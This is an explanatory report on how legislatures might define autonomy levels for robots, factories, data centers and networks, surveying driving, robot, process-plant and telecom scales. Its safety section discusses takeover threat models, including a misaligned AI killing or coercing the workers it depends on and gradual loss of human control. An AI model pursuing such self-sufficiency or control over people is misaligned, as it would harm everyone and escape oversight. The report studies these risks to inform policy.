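# Defining levels of physical autonomy for legal restrictions on robots and automated facilities

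## Why would a law need to say how autonomous a machine or factory is?

Physical autonomy is a loose term for how far a robot, vehicle, factory or data center can work without people. Engineers and regulators already grade it for everyday purposes, such as deciding whether the person behind the wheel of a partly self-driving car has to watch the road. A newer reason to grade it is that some people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) want the law to limit machines and facilities that could keep running with nobody there. They believe that AI systems still need human labor to keep running, and that this need protects everyone. A legislature that agreed would have to define exactly what it was limiting. The word "autonomous" would not be precise enough, because people use it for at least two different properties.

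### Automation, autonomy and self-sufficiency

In a car plant, a robot arm bolted to the floor welds the same twelve points on every door that passes. This is automation, in which a machine does a task that a person would otherwise do, under conditions somebody fixed in advance. If a door arrives crooked, the arm welds the wrong spot.

Another robot might look at whatever part arrives, work out where to weld it, and switch to another job when the parts run out. This robot has a good deal of autonomy, which is the degree to which a system chooses and carries out its actions without human direction. But it would soon stop if nobody brought it steel, changed its worn welding tips or fixed the motor in its elbow. A plant would have self-sufficiency if it could keep running, repair itself and replace its parts with no human labor, including the labor of fetching materials and making spare parts.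 No plant does this today. Existing plants have human dependence, meaning that they would stop or degrade if people stopped working in them.

*The 7 Deadly Myths of Autonomous Systems* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) calls it a mistake to treat autonomy as a single property. It splits autonomy into self-sufficiency and "self-directedness", or freedom from outside control. A machine can have much more of one than the other. In 2026 a humanoid robot ran a half-marathon in Beijing almost seven minutes faster than the human record, but a human crew trailed behind it in case something broke, as Barez (2026) notes in *AI robots can go rogue*. A solar-powered weather buoy is closer to the reverse case, since it decides nothing and can go a long time without a visit. Bradshaw and colleagues also reject the idea that levels of autonomy make a useful roadmap, which is awkward for a legislature,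 because a legal limit has to draw a line somewhere.

A law must also specify whether it grades a task, a machine or a whole facility. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate about the future of physical work with Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organization METR, newsletter writer Timothy B. Lee observed that a simple, cheap robot can already do 90% of the task in most jobs, provided a person sets the box of parts down next to it. A plant may automate its welding this way, even with quite capable robots, and still stop production when the person who brings the parts goes home. A law would cover this plant if it graded tasks but not if it graded whole facilities.

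A facility could also run without people even if none of its machines were very autonomous, provided that many simple machines together covered every job. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on how fast robot production could grow, makes a similar point about machines that reproduce. Single robots probably could not copy themselves, but a set of factories making parts for one another's machines might. Even a single facility may be too small a unit to assess, because a plant with no staff still depends indirectly on people if it buys its bearings from a staffed factory.

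### The safety argument

The case for a limit starts from AI systems' dependence on people for upkeep. These systems run on chips that sit in buildings, draw power from a grid and eventually fail, and people keep all of this going. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need the work of tens of millions of people.

An AI system that needs human labor for power, repairs and chips cannot outlast a general human refusal to supply that labor. Suppose such a system developed aims its makers did not intend and acted against people. If it killed the workers who run the grid and make the chips, it would destroy what sustains it, as AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has argued. If it spared them but they stopped cooperating, it would run down more slowly as parts failed and nobody replaced them. A self-sufficient system would not have this limit, and in a separate essay Cotra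 treats self-sufficiency as something AI systems must reach before they could kill everyone and survive.

A law that reserved some of the necessary work for humans would keep the obstacle in place whatever aims the AI systems had, even if nobody had solved alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the aims their makers intend. Cotra does not draw this policy conclusion in her essay, where she uses self-sufficiency as a milestone for forecasting.

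The argument also has a political version, which applies even if the machines are perfectly obedient. Governments have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that this need has held rulers to account. On this view, full automation could let every state ignore its people, as an oil state can. Perlo, Robev and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, warn that robots could make employers less responsive to workers and might even help someone carry out a coup. A law meant to guard against a rogue AI system would protect human jobs in power stations, chip plants and repair crews, while one meant to guard against a ruler who needs nobody would protect the jobs of soldiers, police and most ordinary taxpayers.

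AI systems' dependence on people gives less protection than the bare argument suggests. The number of people needed matters a great deal, because a refusal by millions is far harder to break than one by a few hundred. Cotra says that once AI systems need only thousands or hundreds of people, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors could be enough. She also grants that AI systems might take over the world and hold it while still relying on people for key physical tasks.

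Lee imagines workers wearing cameras and earpieces and doing exactly what an AI system tells them. He hopes people would not put up with it. Forethought, however, expects AI-directed human labor to arrive before fully autonomous factories, because it requires advances only in AI's cognitive abilities, not in robots. A factory run this way would depend heavily on people but leave them very little control.

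Refusing can also do too much harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes dependence in the other direction, where people could still stop AI systems but society relies on those systems so heavily that nobody dares to. For example, shutting down the grid that powers a data center would also cut off the hospitals it supplies. AI's dependence on people therefore seems to be good protection against a sudden attempt to kill everyone, but weak protection against a slow loss of control in which most people keep going to work.

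### Who wants limits and who opposes them

Few people have proposed a legal limit for this exact reason. The plainest proposal is an unnamed reader's comment on an essay by Lee in Understanding AI. The reader suggested banning robots agile enough to mend power lines or replace failed servers, partly to protect jobs and partly to make sure "the computers still need us to maintain them". Another reader would allow repair robots only under an on-site operator, who might control up to ten of them.

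Some broader proposals overlap with this idea, but for different reasons. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) at the research organization RAND suggest that governments could ban fully autonomous operations that make and deliver hazardous materials, though they worry mainly about hijacked robots. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario offered as a recommendation, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. Cooperating countries also confine AI-run industry to monitored zones and let robot production grow no more than fourfold a year. These rules limit how many robots there are and where they work, but not how much they can do without people.

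Opponents of a limit start with the benefits society would lose. Forethought's note warns about AI takeover, but it also says cheap physical labor could relieve hunger and disease and give everyone the comfort that only the very rich have now. Labor shortages are another argument against a limit. Ono (2026), in *Why governance is the new infrastructure for physical AI*, reports that aging populations are already pushing industry to adopt AI just to keep operating, and a law that reserved jobs for people would be of little use where there was nobody to fill them. One of the Understanding AI readers argued that alignment may be hard, but if it works, society gets the productivity as well.

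Binder objects that limits would not hold. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would go up in a neighboring state, and if one country abstained, another would soon have a far larger industrial base. Binder calculates that a fully automated economy using American production methods could double its output roughly every year, and concludes that some government would allow the robots with that much growth at stake.

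The objection about enforcement seems stronger than the one about cost. Binder also calculates that if people still had to do one task in twenty, output could grow twentyfold before the economy needed more workers, because people freed from the other nineteen tasks could move to the remaining one. Binder uses this to argue that a few tasks that are hard to automate would not prevent explosive growth. It also suggests that a law reserving a small, well-chosen share of the work for people might cost rather little for some time, though such a law would not stop a neighbor from reserving none.

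Some doubt that a law is necessary. Lee argued in an earlier Vox article, summarized in Electronic Design's *Robots will not achieve world domination*, that machines would probably keep needing people, because robots able to fix everything would be so complex that they would need still more robots to service them. Lee now puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%, while Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten. Anyone who agrees with Lee can reasonably wait to draft a law.

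### Does any law already do this?

No known law in force restricts a factory, mine or data center because it can run without people, though a search of every country's industrial codes might find one. Some safety rules do require staff. American nuclear power plants, for example, must keep licensed operators in the control room. But these rules exist to prevent accidents, and a plant could meet them while automating all its other work. Perlo and colleagues examined policy in the United States, the European Union and Britain, and found that existing robot standards and self-driving car statutes leave serious gaps even for more familiar risks.

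Two American bills come closest to this kind of law, though neither has been enacted. Senator Bernie Sanders's March 2026 draft of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026) would halt the building and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passed certain protections. It covers sites that develop or run AI models "at scale", as well as sites above 20 megawatts with either very power-dense server racks or liquid cooling. The protections include policies to prevent AI from displacing workers, and later data centers would have to create union jobs, but the definition of a covered site doesn't depend on how many people the site needs to operate.

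The other bill, from September 2026, would ban superintelligent AI. Sanders and Casar's summary in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines the banned systems by their abilities and does not mention robots or facilities.

### What a usable definition must do

A definition first has to let the owner of a plant know, before building it, whether the plan is legal. American courts can strike down a criminal statute so vague that ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, and laws of this kind could carry heavy penalties. The superintelligence bill would allow up to 20 years in prison. It would also cover systems that someone could "easily" modify to match human abilities, and a developer might not know how easy the modification has to be. A plant owner would have the same problem with a ban on factories "substantially able to operate without human labor".

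The legal test must also be measurable, preferably by an inspector who does not have to take the company's word. Twenty megawatts is a good test by this standard. The rule about on-site operators is a poor one because, as another Understanding AI reader objected, nobody can easily see whether a robot has a wireless link to the internet, whereas its dexterity is easier to observe. Dependence on people is harder to measure than either, because it concerns what would happen if they left, which an inspector can't observe while they are still working there.

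Vermeer and colleagues expect that even law-abiding firms might satisfy the letter of a ban while escaping its purpose. For example, an owner could get around a ban on unstaffed factories by hiring one guard who never touches a machine. Sanders's draft prevents one such tactic by adding together connected sites under common control, so that a company cannot split one large data center into several small ones side by side. Its broader test, the phrase "at scale", would also cover an AI data center of 19 megawatts. But because the phrase has no number attached, it gives builders less notice of what the law covers.

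Finally, the definition has to keep working as technology changes. A law about humanoid robots would miss much of what Binder expects, such as self-driving excavators and tools mounted directly on robot arms. The proposed ban on dexterous robots would also become outdated. Lee points out that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if people rebuilt the world's machines with bigger knobs. Cotra thinks self-sufficiency might come from tiny machines modeled on living things, which no rule about robot hands would cover. A test based only on whether a facility would keep running without people could still work after all of these changes, but inspectors would find it the hardest to apply.

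## How are cars and robots graded for autonomy?

Engineers have been writing scales of autonomy for almost fifty years, so a legislature would not have to invent one. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who worked on remotely operated undersea vehicles at MIT, described a ten-level scale for how a person and a computer can share a decision. At the lowest level, the person does everything. Around the middle, the computer proposes an action and carries it out if the person approves. One level higher, it acts unless the person objects in time. At the highest level, it decides and acts without consulting anyone.

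In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens argued that a single number leaves out too much. They divided a task into gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and gave each stage its own level. A radar system that tracks every ship nearby but leaves the steering to the captain would score high for gathering and analyzing information and low for choosing and carrying out actions.

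*A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to adapt Sheridan's ten levels to cars, partly because those levels allow for a person and a machine driving together. But carmakers, journalists and regulators mostly use a different, six-level scale.

### What the driving levels measure

SAE International, an association of engineers, defines the six levels in its J3016 standard. The latest edition is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). A car's level shows how a person and a machine divide up the driving, not how well the car drives. To describe that division, SAE first breaks driving into parts.

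The dynamic driving task is everything involved in operating a vehicle in traffic from moment to moment, such as steering, braking, watching the road, changing lanes and signaling. It excludes choosing where to go and when. SAE calls the part of this task that involves watching the road and reacting to what is there "object and event detection and response." A system can steer well and still be poor at this. For example, it might stay in the center of a lane for an hour and then fail to detect a mattress lying in it.

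Fallback is the response, by a person or the system itself, when an automated system fails or leaves the conditions it was designed for. A person who takes over may keep driving by hand. A system that handles its own fallback must reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash, for example on the shoulder with the hazard lights flashing.

The conditions a driving system is designed for, such as place, weather and speed, are called its operational design domain. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that works only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles an hour.

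The levels follow from who does each part:

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and reacting | Fallback | Operational design domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A person who stands ready | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
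| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

A system must share the driving continuously to rise above Level 0. Automatic emergency braking doesn't count, because it acts only for a moment and leaves the driver's job unchanged. Basic cruise control doesn't count either, because it holds a speed but doesn't respond to the car in front. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps its distance from that car, is Level 1, and a car that also steers itself within its lane is Level 2. The driver still has to watch the road the whole time, because the system won't detect everything.

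At Level 3, the system also monitors the road. The person can look away but has to take over when the system alerts them, and SAE expects the system to keep driving for at least several seconds after the alert. At Level 4, nobody has to be ready to take over. SAE therefore classifies a system as Level 3 if it can park itself when there is a clear shoulder but needs a person when there isn't. SAE doesn't allow fractional levels such as 3.5.

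Level 5 removes the limits of the operational design domain. The car must be able to drive on any road and in any weather that a typically skilled driver could manage, though it may still stop for a flood or a whiteout.

The step from Level 3 to Level 4, where driving no longer depends on a person, would matter most for a law about human dependence. An inspector could not identify this step by looking for an empty driver's seat, because under the 2021 edition a car with nobody in it can still be Level 3 if a person somewhere else has to stand ready to take over.

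A higher level also doesn't mean a more capable machine. SAE notes that Level 4 shuttles have run on enclosed airport routes for decades, and that a Level 3 car that drives on open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. It therefore treats the numbers as names for different divisions of labor, not as ranks, although Kim and colleagues observe that people still rank cars by them. A ban on Level 4 and above would cover the airport shuttle but not the more capable Level 3 car. SAE says an accurate description of a system must give both its level and its operational design domain, and a law that used the levels would have to specify both.

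### Grading a Waymo car

Božović (2026), in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take*, puts the robotaxis of the American company Waymo at Level 4. Applying the table gives the same result. When a Waymo car carries a passenger with nobody in the driver's seat, its software steers and controls the speed, which makes it at least Level 2. The software also has to detect cyclists and red lights, because there is no driver to do it, so the car is at least Level 3. If a sensor fails, the passenger has no duty to take over and the car must bring itself to a safe stop, which makes it at least Level 4. It isn't Level 5, because the service works only in certain areas.

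Occasional help from a distance does not change this result. Suppose the car stops for an object in its lane, and a remote worker sees through its cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to go ahead. SAE classes this as remote assistance, because the worker gives advice while the car keeps control of its own movement. If the car relied on the worker to take the controls when it failed, even occasionally, it would be Level 3.

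The robotaxi is easy to grade because one system drives it for the whole trip. SAE grades each driving feature separately, and an ordinary car may have several. It might have Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 highway system, a Level 3 system for traffic jams and a Level 4 system that parks the car after its owner gets out. A statute on "Level 4 vehicles" would have to specify whether it covers a car whose only Level 4 feature is parking.

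### Who decides the level

Under J3016, the manufacturer decides a feature's level based on design intent, meaning the division of work it planned. SAE describes levels as "assigned, rather than measured" because it does not believe anyone could write tests that would conclusively establish a feature's level.

The rule has some odd results. A Level 4 prototype is still Level 4 when a test driver sits behind the wheel, ready to take over. A Level 5 system that encounters a road it can't handle does not automatically drop to Level 4. Someone who falls asleep in a Level 3 car still counts under the standard as the person ready to take over.

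Design intent also affects whether a car counts as Level 5. SAE would still call a car Level 5 if its maker limited it to the United States because of foreign laws or a poor business case abroad, rather than because of the technology. Two cars restricted to the same area could therefore have different levels, depending on the reason for the restriction.

The rule makes sense for SAE's purposes because people in the car use the level to know what they have to do, and they couldn't rely on it if it changed with every fault or careless user. The rule works much less well for a legal restriction. An inspector could watch a car drive itself for a month and still not prove that its maker meant it to do so without supervision. A company that wanted a lower level could also describe its design accordingly, and regulators' disputes with Tesla and Uber were roughly about this. Courts do infer intentions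 from documents, and they could look at engineering plans, test records and owner's manuals, but most of these come from the company itself.

SAE calls its levels technical rather than legal and attaches no requirements to them, although it hopes they will help legislators decide what a law covers. In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), the chair of the committee behind J3016 compares the document to a constitution because it sets out the fundamentals and more specialized groups write their own definitions to fit them.

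A standards catalogue still listed SAE International's 2021 edition as active in August 2026. SAE wrote it with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes an equivalent document and has marked that version for revision. The German standards institute DIN lists a project to replace it that began in August 2023.

A statute that borrowed the levels would need to name an edition, because SAE revises the definitions. Earlier editions allowed only Levels 4 and 5 for a vehicle built solely to run without a driver on board. The 2021 edition also allows Level 3 if a remote person can take over. If a law used SAE's term for such vehicles and followed the newest edition, the range of vehicles it covered would have changed without legislators voting on it.

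The next edition of J3016 may not be much easier to use. Kim and colleagues reviewed the published complaints about the standard and held a three-hour workshop with seven experts from universities, government bodies and the car industry. They concluded that J3016 doesn't give its various users the clarity they need, but that a clearly better standard would be hard to write. In one survey they cite, 92% of European consumers thought they could already buy a self-driving car, although no Level 3 car had yet reached the European market.

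### Definitions for robots

Robots have no autonomy scale as well known as the one for cars. ISO 8373, *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that moves around, handles objects or positions them. The standard defines autonomy as the ability to do intended tasks without human intervention, based on the machine's current state and what it senses.

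The ISO definition of a robot is of little use to a legislator. It gives every robot a degree of autonomy but sets no levels, so a law on "robots with a degree of autonomy" would cover all of them, from a robot vacuum cleaner to a humanoid.

ISO's draft of the next edition keeps both definitions. It adds a note that one can evaluate a robot's degree of autonomy for a particular application by the quality of its decisions and by its independence. The note gives no units for either measure and doesn't explain how to grade a robot that makes excellent decisions but needs frequent help.

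Researchers who study how people work with robots mostly define autonomy more narrowly. According to *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction*, they usually mean the degree to which a robot operates without continuous supervision or intervention from a human operator. An inspector could try to count interventions, but the definition covers only interventions by the operator, not those by a mechanic.

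ISO 7334 (ISO, 2025) defines levels of automation and autonomy for excavators and other earth-moving machines. The standard, like SAE's, imposes no requirements.

China reportedly has a 2025 industry standard that sorts humanoid robots into five levels of intelligence, according to how well they perceive, make decisions, carry out movements and work with others. The standard is voluntary.

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), known as ISO/IEC 22989, defines autonomy much more strictly for AI systems in general. Under this standard, a system is autonomous only if it can change its own goals or its intended domain without outside intervention, control or oversight. A system that completes its whole mission unaided but cannot change the mission is only fully automated.

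By this definition, almost no robot in use today is autonomous. A robotaxi can drive all day, but it cannot decide to deliver packages instead. It does, however, perform its intended task without a human driver, which is roughly what autonomy means in ISO 8373. SAE avoids the word "autonomous", partly because it obscures whether a vehicle depends on communication or cooperation with anything outside it.

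If a statute doesn't define "autonomous", a court could find support for either meaning. Under ISO/IEC 22989, even a self-sufficient factory would not be autonomous if it kept making only the products its owners had chosen. A law that used this definition could miss the kind of facility that worries people who want limits.

### A scale written for legislators

*The Two Axes of Robot Classification*, published in July 2026 by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, is meant to be more usable for lawmakers and includes draft definitions they could copy into a bill. It grades a robot's body separately from its control system, the software that governs how the robot behaves. A software change can therefore move a robot up or down the scale even if its body stays the same.

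Alden and Michael (2026), two of the foundation's researchers, explain the reasoning in a companion post, *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is*. They warn that vague definitions can cover robot vacuums when the target is warehouse machines, and that bills that define robots by body shape can exempt a machine just because it rolls instead of walking.

The scale rests on a hierarchy of three terms. A motion is a single physical movement, such as turning a wrist. An action is a series of motions that gets one thing done, such as picking up a plate. A task is a series of actions that achieves a goal, such as loading a dishwasher. The class of a control system depends on which of these it can plan for itself:

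- A non-autonomous system plans nothing. A person has written out every motion beforehand or directs the robot live from somewhere else.
- A low-autonomy system works out the motions for each action and adjusts them to what its sensors detect. People have specified all the possible sequences of actions in advance.
- A high-autonomy system works out the sequence of actions itself, including which objects to handle and in what order.

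The wheeled carriers that warehouses call autonomous mobile robots rate low on autonomy despite their name, because they steer around obstacles but do not decide what job to do.

A wheeled robot with one arm that replaces failed drives in a data center is classified by its body as a mobile manipulation robot, meaning it can both move around and handle objects. Its control system is non-autonomous if a technician guides the arm remotely, or if the robot repeats movements fixed by a programmer without responding to its surroundings.

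A robot with a camera follows a fixed routine. It travels to the rack, opens the latch, pulls out the drive and inserts a new one. If it can find the latch and adjust its grip, it is low-autonomy. If someone tells it only to deal with the failed drives, and it works out which ones to pull and what to move out of the way first, it is high-autonomy.

The foundation offers three ways to define what a bill covers, and each would treat this drive-changing robot differently. A bill could cover the deployed combination, "a robot operating under a high-autonomy control system". It would then apply to the robot only while that software was running, so an owner who expected an inspection could avoid the restrictions by loading the fixed routine the night before.

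A bill could instead cover any robot with the hardware to run such a system. Owners could then no longer avoid the restriction by swapping software, but the law would also cover an owner who had only ever used the fixed routine. It would also be hard to tell which robots were capable. The foundation notes that high-autonomy robots today usually carry powerful processors, but that they could plan their actions on distant servers. If so, a robot with a modest computer and a network connection might qualify.

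The last option is to cover only the software. Whoever develops or supplies the control system would then have to comply, possibly before anyone had installed it in a robot. This might suit a licensing scheme for developers, but an inspector would learn little from it about what was happening inside a particular building.

The proposal has one clear advantage over J3016 for enforcement, which is that a robot's class depends on what its control system does, not on what the manufacturer intended. An inspector could give the drive-changer an unfamiliar job, such as one with a cable in the way or two drives in the wrong slots, and see whether it found a sequence of actions that nobody had written.

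The lines between the classes are not entirely firm. If a developer wrote out ten thousand sequences and let the robot choose among them, the robot might be very versatile and still count as low-autonomy. A company could also dispute what counts as an action. The draft defines an action as a series of motions that accomplishes "a discrete operation" and gives picking up an object as the example, but a court would need more examples than that. If replacing a drive is one discrete operation, a robot that works out how to do it is only planning motions and falls into the lower class.

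The scale also covers only robots, leaving out cars, drones and boats, which the foundation expects other laws to handle. The foundation defines robots broadly enough to include computer-controlled milling machines and 3D printers, and advises drafters who don't want to regulate those to pick a narrower term. But the draft has no grades for the pumps, transformers and cooling equipment that a factory or data center also depends on, and no class for a whole facility.

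### Repair, energy and spare parts

All of these scales grade how a machine carries out a task, but not what keeps it working. SAE mentions repair and maintenance, but counts them among "fleet operations", along with dispatching cars and dealing with the police. All of these fall outside the dynamic driving task, so a robotaxi that people must charge, clean and repair every night can have the same Level 4 rating as one that needs no human upkeep.

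SAE's treatment of failure shows that its levels serve a very different purpose from a test of self-sufficiency. In one of its examples, a Level 4 car develops a fault in a city center, turns on its hazard lights, pulls over, parks and summons help. For road safety this is a success, because nobody gets hurt and no passenger has to act. A factory could likewise meet the equivalent of Level 4 even if it shut down safely at every fault and waited for a mechanic.

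ISO 8373 defines autonomy as performing intended tasks "without human intervention". The drive-changer can replace drives without help, so it meets this definition even though people deliver the new drives and fix its arm.

On the foundation's scale, a machine that needs less human attention can even get a lower grade. A milling machine that follows a fixed program is non-autonomous, although with enough metal loaded it may work all weekend with nobody in the building. A humanoid that can figure out almost any household chore is high-autonomy, even if a technician has to reset it every afternoon. A law that restricted only high-autonomy systems would apply to the humanoid but not the milling machine.

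Such a law might still delay self-sufficient facilities. Breakdowns vary too much for a fixed script to handle them all, so a plant that repaired itself would probably need some high-autonomy robots. However, the law would be too broad for this purpose, because it would also restrict a kitchen robot that loads the dishwasher and goes back to the shop every month for maintenance.

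## How do chemical plants, telecom networks and factories grade their autonomy?

The scales for cars and robots each grade one machine. Companies that run chemical plants, telephone networks and factories have written scales for whole installations, mostly modeled on the six driving levels. These are closer to what a law about facilities would need, and one of them covers breakdowns and repairs. But the top level means something different in each industry.

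### Process plants

A process plant makes its product by moving material through connected equipment, such as the furnaces and distillation columns of an oil refinery. In these plants, automatic controllers have long held temperatures and pressures steady while operators watch from a control room and step in when something drifts. A scale of autonomy for these plants therefore mostly measures how much operators still have to intervene.

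In 2016, NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industries, suggested three levels of autonomy in a recommendation on running plants remotely. *Industrie-Sicht auf Autonomie* ("An industry view of autonomy"), by Thomas Gamer and colleagues at the engineering company ABB (2019), sets out six levels, from a plant under complete human control to one that handles every situation itself, possibly with nobody there. In *Levels of autonomy in production logistics*, Krä, Eckart and colleagues (2022) explain that Gamer's group treats autonomy as the highest level of automation, at which a plant learns and adapts to conditions that nobody programmed it for.

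In 2020 the ARC Advisory Group, a market research firm, published another six-level model. Level 0 is a plant with no autonomy, Levels 1 and 2 are degrees of automation, and Levels 3 to 5 degrees of autonomy. *Achieving Autonomous Operations*, by Litjens, Henkel and Opmeer, points out that ARC described the levels only in general terms and gave plants no specific guidance on how to reach them.

Litjens, Henkel and Opmeer, whose careers have been at Cargill, Nobian and Shell, describe a much more detailed scale that NAMUR has since built on ARC's levels with WIB, another association of automation users. It treats Levels 1 and 2 as groundwork and defines the other three:

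- At Level 3, selected sections of the plant, called process units, are semi-autonomous. People have to intervene when conditions leave a defined range.
- At Level 4, selected units run by themselves from one planned shutdown to the next. People look after the remaining units, and breakdowns rarely stop the plant.
- At Level 5, every unit runs by itself between planned shutdowns, and breakdowns never stop the plant unexpectedly. People mainly do maintenance during the shutdowns, when the plant also gets its replacements, upgrades and expansions.

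The full scale is a set of three tables, which WIB and NAMUR call maturity matrices. The asset management table covers the equipment, including its design, sensors and maintenance. The process management table covers control of the process, including alarms and computer models of the plant. The production management table covers scheduling, product tracking and dealing with disruptions. Each row lists the features a plant needs at each level for one topic, and the steps from one level to the next. One row under maintenance, for example, covers replacing human activities with robots.

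Litjens and colleagues illustrate the row on process control with an imaginary chemical company. The company starts at Level 2, where operators monitor a traditional control system and intervene when necessary. It then installs controls that use a mathematical model to predict when the process will go off track, instead of only reacting afterward. The plant now runs more steadily and is at Level 3, but people still do much of the work of starting it up and shutting it down.

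To reach Level 4, the company adds software that recognizes whether the plant is starting up, running normally or shutting down, and responds accordingly. At Level 5, the last step, if an important instrument such as a sensor fails, the system switches to a backup or to a different way of controlling the process, and keeps the plant running until the next planned shutdown. The controls also retune themselves as conditions change.

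A chemical plant has to keep running to reach Level 5 on the WIB/NAMUR scale, whereas a Level 4 car can stop at every fault and keep its rating. The scale is therefore a better guide than the driving levels to how much a system depends on people. It is also easier to check in one respect, because an inspector could compare a plant's claimed level with its records of unplanned stops.

The definition does not specify how long a plant must run between planned shutdowns, so a refinery that runs for four years and a plant that stops for maintenance every month could both be Level 5. *Industrial autonomous systems* (Müller, Müller and colleagues, 2021) studied about 200 publications and found no agreement on what an autonomous industrial system is. Its own definition does not set a minimum duration either, but comes closer to giving one. One of its four characteristics is "self-containedness",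 which requires a precise statement of the system's goals and scope, for example how long it can do without human intervention.

### Telecom networks

Telecom operators can do much of their work remotely, even though their networks are spread over thousands of masts, cables and equipment rooms. *Autonomous Networks* (2019), from the industry association TM Forum, divides this work into five activities and grades networks by whether people or systems carry out each one. The activities are setting the goal (which the industry calls "intent"), collecting data and noticing what is happening ("awareness"), finding out why ("analysis"), deciding what to do, and doing it.

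The version in TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) assigns them as follows:

| Level | Execution | Awareness | Analysis | Decision | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | People | People | People | People | People |
| 1 | Both | Both | People | People | People |
| 2 | Systems | Both | Both | People | People |
| 3 | Systems | Systems | Both | Both | People |
| 4 | Systems | Systems | Systems | Systems | Both |
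| 5 | Systems | Systems | Systems | Systems | Systems |

Levels below Level 5 apply to individual scenarios rather than a whole network. A scenario is one kind of work in one part of the network, such as managing faults in the radio equipment. Only Level 5 requires autonomy in every scenario. Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026) attributes most of the confusion about operators' Level 4 announcements to this distinction.

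To score a scenario, an operator answers a questionnaire about the tasks within each activity. One sample question from TM Forum, weighted at 5%, is whether the system collects data automatically when radio equipment fails. The operator gets the most credit if the system does this unaided, less if people wrote the collection rules, less again if people choose the data each time, and the least if people collect the data themselves. The answers combine into a score that can be a fraction, such as 2.8, whereas SAE does not allow fractional levels for cars.

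3GPP, which writes the technical standards for mobile networks, also grades autonomy task by task. iTecSpec's *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels* reproduces the standard, which marks each task "Human", "Human & System" or "System". "Human & System" covers any division of the work, whether people do nearly all of the task or nearly none.

The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecoms, has a similar scheme for rating "intelligence levels". Under its April 2023 recommendation, M.3385, evaluators divide the object they are evaluating into dimensions, sub-dimensions and tasks before rating it. TTC, a Japanese standards body, has adopted the recommendation.

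A high score can apply to just one part of a network's operations. In June 2026 NBN Co, which runs Australia's national broadband network, received a validated Level 4 for how it handles atmospheric ducting, a weather condition that bends radio signals and weakens wireless connections. According to Telecoms Tech News, an AI agent predicts the loss of quality, finds the cause, applies a fix and reverses it if necessary, all without human intervention in the "standard operational flow". The rating does not extend to anything outside that flow or to the rest of NBN Co's network.

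The physical work mostly falls outside these scores. 3GPP's grading of new radio equipment, in iTecSpec's *Generic autonomous network level*, covers seven tasks, such as preparing configuration data and making test calls, but not carrying the equipment up a mast and attaching it. Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* reports that T-Mobile's network made about 30,000 antenna adjustments during a winter storm in January 2026 to keep American customers connected. The storm had cut power to more than a million customers, and the adjustments could not repair power lines.

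At Level 4, TM Forum's blueprint still has engineers visiting sites, but aims for them to finish each job in one visit. Its Level 4 target for home broadband would still let technicians handle almost 45% of complaints on site. At Level 5, AI-driven robots would "in principle" make the visits. A Level 5 network would also set its own goals, which might include deciding how to balance customer experience against its carbon footprint. TM Forum expects some operators to stop short of Level 5 because they may not want to exclude people completely.

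No operator is near Level 5. In 2024, about two dozen operators scored their fault management on the new questionnaires, averaging 2.8 for the radio network and 2.5 for the core, which routes calls and data. An IBM executive said in TM Forum's *DTW Ignite* (2025) that 6% of operators claim Level 4. A more recent TM Forum survey found 21% of respondents at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier. Telecoms Tech News reports that none of the 50 operators in a sample tracked by the research firm TeckNexus had removed the human reviewer who handles exceptions.

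Other surveys give quite different results. Fierce Network cites a study by the consulting firm Accenture in which 79% of operators were still at Level 0 or 1, although TM Forum places most operators between Levels 2 and 3. In NVIDIA's *Survey Reveals AI Advances in Telecom*, 88% of organizations put themselves at Levels 1 to 3. The samples surely differ, but a scale that could place the typical company at Level 1 or nearly at Level 3 is not yet ready for legal use.

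Certificates for individual scenarios are more precise. TM Forum had issued 48 for Levels 2, 3 and 4 by November 2025, according to TelecomTV's *TM Forum accelerates industry momentum towards autonomous networks* (2025). A year later it issued more than 35 at a single conference, according to the headline of TeleSemana's *TM Forum otorga más de 35 validaciones de redes autónomas* (2026). An operator can hold several Level 4 certificates and still be at Level 2 or 3 overall.

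### Factories

In 2019 Plattform Industrie 4.0, a German network of ministries, companies and unions working on digital manufacturing, published six levels of autonomy that closely resemble ABB's. At Level 0 a person has full control and no assistance. At Level 1 the system helps with particular functions, but a person makes all the decisions. At Level 2 the system works alone for limited periods in clearly defined areas, toward goals that people set.

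A Level 3 system covers larger areas and warns people of problems. People then confirm the solutions it proposes or take over as the fallback. At Level 4, the system adapts by itself within certain boundaries, and people can monitor it and intervene in an emergency. At Level 5, it operates autonomously in all areas, and people do not need to be present.

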